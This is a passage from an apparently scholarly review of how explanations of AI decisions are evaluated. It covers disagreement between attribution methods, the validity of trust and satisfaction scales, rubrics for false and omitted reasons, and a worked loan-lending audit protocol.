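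A low correlation between automatic scores and human ratings of explanations is also hard to interpret, because either measure could be at fault. Ratings respond to length, simplicity and what people already believe as well as to quality, so they may not be reliable. The raters were not simply careless, because their judgements of whether the answers were right correlated closely with the automatic scores for the answers. The scores and ratings for explanations probably measure different things.

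Neither trust nor reliance measures whether an explanation is correct. Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and study only the quality that people perceive. They also show why no rating of an explanation's text could replace a test against the system. If a developer replaced the system with one that works differently but kept the same explanation, the explanation would be just as convincing but no longer true.

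A score for an explanation's correctness does not need to match human ratings, and a close match would not validate it. Researchers should test the score on models where they know the true cause of the output. To find out whether explanations are useful, they can measure how well people perform tasks with them.

### Different methods, different explanations

When nobody knows the true cause of a model's output, many practitioners run several explanation tools and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared tools in this way, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

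Krishna and colleagues measured such disagreements in several ways, the simplest being the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = inputs in both lists of the top k ÷ k

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For short news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP (a tool that estimates Shapley values) agreed on 95% of the top regions. They also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

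Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many methods calculate different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. Changing the comparison group, for example, can change the reasons given for the same refusal. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods differ in how they treat joint effects. If two inputs add a point to a score only when both are present, removing either one lowers the score by a full point, but each has a Shapley value of half a point.

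Disagreement between methods is a sign of error only when they are meant to calculate the same thing. Researchers need to check this before deciding which result to believe.

### Agreement between methods as evidence

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that people should trust an explanation only if it is robust across methods. Methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same case, within some tolerance, and different explanations for cases that differ in relevant ways. The second requirement guards against methods that agree only because they produce much the same explanation for every case.

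Before a method's agreement counts, the method must also give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Schuster and Boge note that several popular methods fail this test. Some highlight different parts of a picture after a uniform shift in the input, even though the model's prediction stays the same. Rudin found nearly identical highlights for two completely different predictions.

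The proposal is an old idea from science. If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is unlikely to come from the weakness of any one of them. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent their errors are. Suppose a model has ten inputs and each of two methods identifies the most important one 70% of the time, otherwise picking one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right input 49% of the time and on a wrong one only 1% of the time, so they are right 98% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

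Explanation methods often share weaknesses. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German loan data. The three methods gave similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and the status of the applicant's current account, but sometimes differed on the direction or size of an effect. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct than agreement with LIME. But KernelSHAP and LIME both work by altering inputs. Slack and colleagues, cited by Hsia and colleagues, built a classifier that exploits this to hide its use of a sensitive detail from both LIME and SHAP, so the two methods could agree on a false explanation.

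Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and offer no new experiments. They treat robustness as a minimum requirement. Even this requirement may be too strict if the methods calculate different quantities, since it could reject two correct explanations. Nauta and colleagues treat agreement between methods as evidence of coherence, not correctness, and *EXCODER* (2026) follows them. Their view seems too pessimistic for independent methods, but about right for methods that share a flaw.

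### How much an explanation should include

A complete explanation can be too long to read. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned settings, which performs around 10 billion operations to classify one picture. A list of every operation would be a complete explanation, but reading it at one operation a second would take more than 300 years.

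Schuster and Boge describe a proposal by the philosopher Anders Søgaard to treat this as a problem of minimising a weighted sum:

total cost = mismatch between explanation and model + λ × size of the explanation

For the approved loan, suppose the mismatch is the total magnitude of the contributions left out, and the size is the number of inputs named. If λ is 0.3, naming all three inputs gives the formula its lowest value. If λ is 0.6, naming only postcode and income does. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose λ. There is also no accepted pass mark. Löfström and colleagues found no threshold for an acceptable score in any of the 15 surveys they examined.

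Gilpin and colleagues suggest judging a method by how well its explanations do at every level of detail, from the simplest to the most complete, and letting users ask for more detail. A short letter with a full breakdown available on request would fit this advice.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would be the same as the original model, so if people could understand it, the model would not have needed explaining. This is a good argument against expecting a readable account of everything a large model does, but it is weaker for a single decision. The three contributions to the applicant's score fully account for her approval compared with a typical applicant, without reproducing the lender's model.

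The right amount of detail also depends on the question. Schuster and Boge draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that what people are asking for depends on the context. A researcher fixing a faulty model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

For the approved loan, an explanation that names income and debt covers 57% of the contributions, and one that names only postcode covers 43%. If an auditor asks whether the applicant's postcode got her the loan, the postcode explanation is better, even though it is less complete, because without the postcode's 1.3 points she would have scored 0.7 and the lender would have refused her.

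This gives some power to whoever chooses the question. A lender that prefers to answer "Did her income help?" can give a brief, correct and relevant answer without mentioning postcodes. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify an explanation to increase trust when users cannot understand what the simplification leaves out.

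## Rating scales and study designs that could do better

Computed scores work best on explanations made of weights or rules. But many explanations are written in sentences, which a person has to read to judge. Researchers usually ask users to rate these explanations with a questionnaire. Better questionnaires and experiments could solve some of the problems with user ratings, but only if the raters have some way of knowing the right answer.

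### The scales in use

*Measures for explainable AI* contains two lists of statements that Hoffman and colleagues drew from research on what makes explanations good. The Explanation Goodness Checklist is for researchers, ideally ones who did not build the system. They answer yes or no to seven statements, such as that the explanation is detailed enough, that it is complete enough, and that it shows how reliable the system is. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for users, who work with the system and then rate seven very similar statements from 1 to 5, such as that the explanation "seems complete". *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used a version of this scale with an eighth statement, about whether the explanations help people judge when to trust the model.

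Holzinger and colleagues published the ten-item System Causability Scale in 2020. Users rate, among other things, whether the explanation came in time, how detailed and complete it was, and how easy it was to understand. Hoffman and colleagues think the scale combines the merits of the explanation with the user's satisfaction with it.

The most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as that they are confident in the system, and five express distrust, such as that it is misleading. Hoffman and colleagues drew on this scale and several others for their eight-item trust scale.

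Researchers often reword rating scales to suit their study. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a version about the explanation instead of the system. This at least gets people to rate the explanation, but it makes some of the statements odd. It is hard to know what someone means by agreeing that an explanation's "actions" could have negative consequences.

### What testing a scale involves

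A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually check whether people answer its statements in similar ways, using a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Seven statements with an average correlation of .5 give an alpha of .88, well above the usual minimum of .70. Fourteen such statements give .93, so a researcher can raise alpha just by adding similar statements. A high alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure. People may answer them all alike because they enjoyed the study.

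Factor analysis estimates how many separate attitudes lie behind people's answers. A scale also needs evidence of validity, such as different scores for systems known to differ in the quality the scale is meant to measure.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran all these checks on Jian and colleagues' scale. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed badly in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

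The scale was reliable, with an alpha of .94 for the trust statements and .88 for the distrust ones. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it was right and 2.00 when it was wrong, and the results for the car were similar. But the answers did not fit the scale's original model of a single attitude running from distrust to trust. A model with trust and distrust as two related attitudes fitted better, though still not well on every index. An earlier study by Perrig and colleagues (2023) had also favoured the two-attitude model, but it used only a trustworthy AI that estimated property values. Visser and colleagues describe a similar result from 2008 for older kinds of automation.

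The difference matters when researchers reverse the distrust ratings to combine everything into one score. Suppose a loan officer trusts the lender's software with ordinary applications but strongly distrusts it with self-employed people, and gives every statement a 6. Reversing turns her distrust ratings into 2s, so her combined score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 = 4.3. A new colleague with no opinion gives every statement a 2 and scores 3.7. The two scores are close, although only the experienced officer has learned anything about the software. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. They acknowledge that the two factors could partly result from mixing positively and negatively worded statements.

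This is good evidence that the scale detects an AI that visibly fails, but the experiment did not vary the explanations, so it provides no evidence about them.

Researchers disagree about whether the Explanation Satisfaction Scale has been validated. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) call it the only validated measure of satisfaction with AI explanations that they know of, but Baer and colleagues write that nobody has validated it psychometrically. Baer and colleagues' own results suggest that the question matters, because ratings on the five statements they adapted from the scale correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83) but at most .24 with how well people could predict the AI. Similarly, in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, satisfaction and understandability had an estimated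 correlation of about .99.

Some rating scales are tested only for the wording of their questions. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the System Causability Scale into Italian, interviewed users about it, and calculated a content validity ratio for each question. This ratio normally reflects how many experts on a panel consider a question essential. They dropped one of the ten questions because its ratio was below 0.49, a cutoff that requires about three-quarters of a panel to consider the question essential. These steps help make questions clear and relevant, but they cannot show that an explanation with a high score is correct.

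### When users rate correctness

Studies can address these problems by asking users directly about correctness and completeness. Sunny (2025) tried this in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, where 15 people played a loan approval game. They used two AIs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate because 40% of the answers in its training data were random. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanations, the importance of each input, a more detailed account, or an explanation they could question.

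| Explanation | Average trust (1–5) | Average explainability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| Importance of inputs | 3.51 | 3.42 |
| Detailed | 3.87 | 3.76 |
| Interactive | 4.22 | 4.15 |

The explainability ratings were meant to cover correctness, completeness, coherence and usefulness in context, four properties from Nauta and colleagues' list. But the statements in the appendix come from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and none of them measures whether the explanation accurately reflects how the AI works. The paper also gives the rating scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another.

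People who saw no explanation still gave an average rating of 2.81, close to the middle of the scale. The ratings in the two columns also rise almost together, so the explainability ratings add little information to the trust ratings. Each group had about four people, so the averages are imprecise, and Sunny calls the results exploratory.

A larger study with better wording would have the same problem, because the players still could not see how either AI reached its decisions. Suppose a lender approves an applicant partly because of her postcode, but tells her in a letter that her income was the only reason. If she rates the letter 5 out of 5 for correctness, her rating shows only that it seems correct to her. She would notice if the letter misstated her income, but she cannot check how much her income affected the decision.

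Ratings of completeness have the same weakness. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that completeness ratings were among the best predictors of satisfaction, possibly because satisfying explanations feel complete. People can also underrate completeness. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 35% of people who saw the fully correct highlights agreed that the explanations seemed complete, although the highlights covered the entire part of the curve that determined the AI's answer.

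### What a sounder scale needs

Raters need a known answer to compare the explanation with. For the approved loan, an auditor could have the lender's record showing that income contributed +1.2 points, debt −0.5 and postcode +1.3. Hoffman and colleagues' checklist already calls for independent raters, but an independent rater without the record can't check the explanation any better than the applicant can.

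The scale also needs separate items for false statements and omissions. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, compare these to the courtroom promise to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth, and note that an explanation can meet either half to a greater or lesser degree. Raters therefore need a description of what each score means. A lender might use these:

| Score | False statements | Omissions |
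|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every factor, direction and size matches the record | Covers every factor that made up at least 10% of the total |
| 3 | One size is badly wrong, but the factors and directions are right | Leaves out such a factor, but the decision would have been the same without it |
| 1 | Invents a factor, denies one that counted, or reverses a direction | Leaves out a factor that changed the decision |

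Auditors can give a 2 or 4 to cases in between. A letter that correctly reports all three contributions gets 5 for both false statements and omissions. A letter that mentions only income gets 5 for false statements but 1 for omissions, because the applicant would not have got the loan without her postcode. A letter that attributes the postcode's contribution to income and lists the postcode as having no effect gets 1 for false statements and 5 for omissions. If the auditors gave a single overall mark, both bad letters might get a 3, and the lender would not know what to fix.

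Two people using the scale separately should give similar scores. In Baer and colleagues' study, two researchers sorted 200 people's descriptions of the AI's rule into correct, incorrect and none. They agreed on 173, or 86.5%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

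Their kappa was .745, which implies that they would have agreed on about 47% of the descriptions by chance. Low agreement between auditors would suggest that the scores are not clearly defined. High agreement is reassuring only if the auditors have the record, since two people without it could agree because both believed the same misleading letter.

Finally, scores should fall when somebody deliberately damages the explanations. Removing the postcode from a letter should lower its score for omissions, and moving the postcode's share to income should lower its score for false statements. More damage should lower the scores further.

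Dodge and Burnett give an example of damage that is easy to overlook. A system predicts that someone will reoffend and explains that its records contain 80 similar people, of whom 20 reoffended. Because that is only 25%, the explanation undermines the prediction. An alternative version mentions only the 20 who reoffended, which removes the contradiction but leaves out the 60 who did not. Dodge and Burnett expect most people to consider this version worse but know of no way to measure how much worse.

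They also point out that study participants usually see only a handful of a system's explanations, and may never see one that contradicts itself. A developer can generate thousands and count how many contradict themselves. Auditors could then rate a random sample, along with some of the strangest cases.

### Better controls

Even a good scale can mislead in a poorly designed experiment. The experiment needs one group that sees placebic explanations and another that sees none. It also needs cases where the AI is wrong, because otherwise an explanation that makes people accept all of the AI's output would look ideal.

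If the AI makes too many errors, people may give up on it and ignore its explanations. Participants in the 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised suggested about three errors in 20 cases for a study of medical images, and an AI that is right 80% of the time for a study of intensive care admissions. The second design also reports people's performance separately for the AI's right and wrong recommendations. With three errors per person, researchers can say little about any individual and need many participants to compare groups.

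To test whether an explanation teaches people about a system, researchers should choose a task that people cannot solve alone. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people often classified images correctly despite badly placed highlights, probably because they recognised what was in the pictures. Baer and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment by using wiggly curves. The task must not be impossible either. Dodge and Burnett recall an experiment in which everyone correctly predicted some of an AI's actions, even without explanations, and hardly anyone predicted others. Researchers cannot use either kind of question to tell which explanation is better, so they should run a small pilot study to find and remove such questions.

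Researchers can also vary correctness by degrees, as Baer and colleagues did. Developers usually have to choose between explanations that are fairly similar. Comparing a perfect explanation with an absurd one shows that people notice absurdity, but detecting smaller differences requires more participants. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, but scores varied more than they had expected when explanations were fully correct. They would have needed roughly 125 people in each of the 100% and 85% correctness groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 percentage points between the groups' scores.

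Baer and colleagues' AI was always right, so they suggest that future experiments vary the AI's accuracy and the explanation's correctness separately. If an AI follows a bad rule, a correct explanation describes a poor way to do the task, and a false explanation may describe a better one. Only an experiment with both accurate and inaccurate AIs can show whether users respond to how truthfully an explanation describes the AI or to how good a method it describes.

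### A protocol for the loan system

A lender could combine these ideas in a short study. It would first make a practice version of its points system with an added rule that deducts points for certain postcodes, so that it knows the true reasons for every decision. It would then write four versions of each decision letter, all with the same length and layout: one that gives the true reasons in full, one that leaves out the postcode, one that attributes the postcode deduction to debt, and one that gives no reasons.

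Two auditors with the scoring records rate the letters separately, without knowing which versions they are reading. Meanwhile, the lender randomly assigns loan officers to one version each. They read 20 practice decisions with letters and then do three things:

1. They predict the system's decisions on new applicants, without letters. Some applicants come in pairs that differ only in postcode, where the system accepts one and refuses the other. An officer who ignores postcodes will give the same answer for both and get exactly one right.
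2. They decide on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, with the system's recommendations and letters. The system is wrong about one loan in five.
3. They rate their trust, their distrust and their satisfaction with the letters.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Auditors score the damaged letters as highly as the true ones | The auditors' scale does not work, so the lender should fix it before using the scores |
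| Officers get more postcode pairs right with the full letters than with the empty ones | The full letters taught them about the postcode rule |
| Officers do no better with the full letters | The letters are correct, but officers did not learn the rule from them |
| Officers reject more of the system's mistakes without rejecting more of its right answers | The letters help with decisions |
| Trust is about equal with the full letters and the ones that blame debt | Trust is not sensitive to this kind of error |
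| Officers predict better but trust the system less with the full letters | The letters probably exposed a bad rule, so the loss of trust is reasonable |

To conclude that trust is about equal, the lender would need an equivalence test and enough officers to make it informative.

### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 studies that tested explainable AI systems with users. Few of the questionnaires in these studies were even partly validated: 4 of the 28 on trust, 5 of the 18 on how understandable the system was, and 1 of the 15 on satisfaction with explanations. Only 26 of the 65 studies asked whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying. The others measured things like trust in the whole system, so a good result could have come from the system rather than the explanation. Mangold and colleagues also excluded some papers because they could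 not tell what the researchers had measured or how.

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found similar problems. They examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82. They rejected 84 because they had no evaluation with users, 39 because nobody had evaluated the explanation, and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. People without medical training, for example, would lack the knowledge to evaluate predictions of breast cancer.

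*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 97 user studies, reports that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on the understanding they could demonstrate.

At the 2025 seminar, Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Nava Tintarev noted that researchers have rarely repeated each other's studies. The seminar's report recommends checking that an explanation is true to the model before testing it on users, and warns that Hoffman and colleagues' trust questionnaire tends to measure other things along with trust. But it also lists an auditor's self-reported trust among the most important measures for an audit, alongside fidelity and actual understanding. An auditor's trust may be a reasonable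 result of an audit, but it is not evidence that the explanations are correct.

### When nobody knows the answer

The strongest practical objection is that known answers exist mainly in artificial cases. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues argue that researchers cannot use data with known answers to evaluate explanations in healthcare, because an explanation's success depends on the user and the context as well as the AI. They are right about usefulness, which only a study with suitable users can show, but whether a diagnostic program used a mark outside the lungs doesn't depend on which doctor reads the explanation.

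Another problem in lending is that nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, as the seminar's report notes. This makes it hard to test whether explanations help officers catch wrongful refusals. A lender could approve a small random sample of the people its system would refuse and see who repays, although it would lose money on some of them. The lender can still test whether an explanation is correct, since it can find out why its system refused someone without knowing whether that person would have repaid.

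With a real system, the lender can often find some of the true reasons for a decision, for example by running the application again with a different postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. Auditors can then mark some statements as false and some omissions as serious, though they still won't have a full list of true reasons. They need a "cannot tell" option for the rest, and the lender should report how often they use it. If they choose it for 70% of the statements in the letters, a high average score for the remaining 30% is weak evidence of how accurate the letters are as a whole.

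The lender can also plant a known rule in a copy of its real system, which is more realistic than a simple points system. But an explanation tool that finds a planted postcode rule may still miss a subtler one that the system learned by itself. The damage in a test can be unrealistic too. Baer and colleagues moved their highlights sideways, and acknowledge that real tools may make other kinds of errors. A lender should collect mistakes its explanation tool has actually made and include them among the damaged letters.
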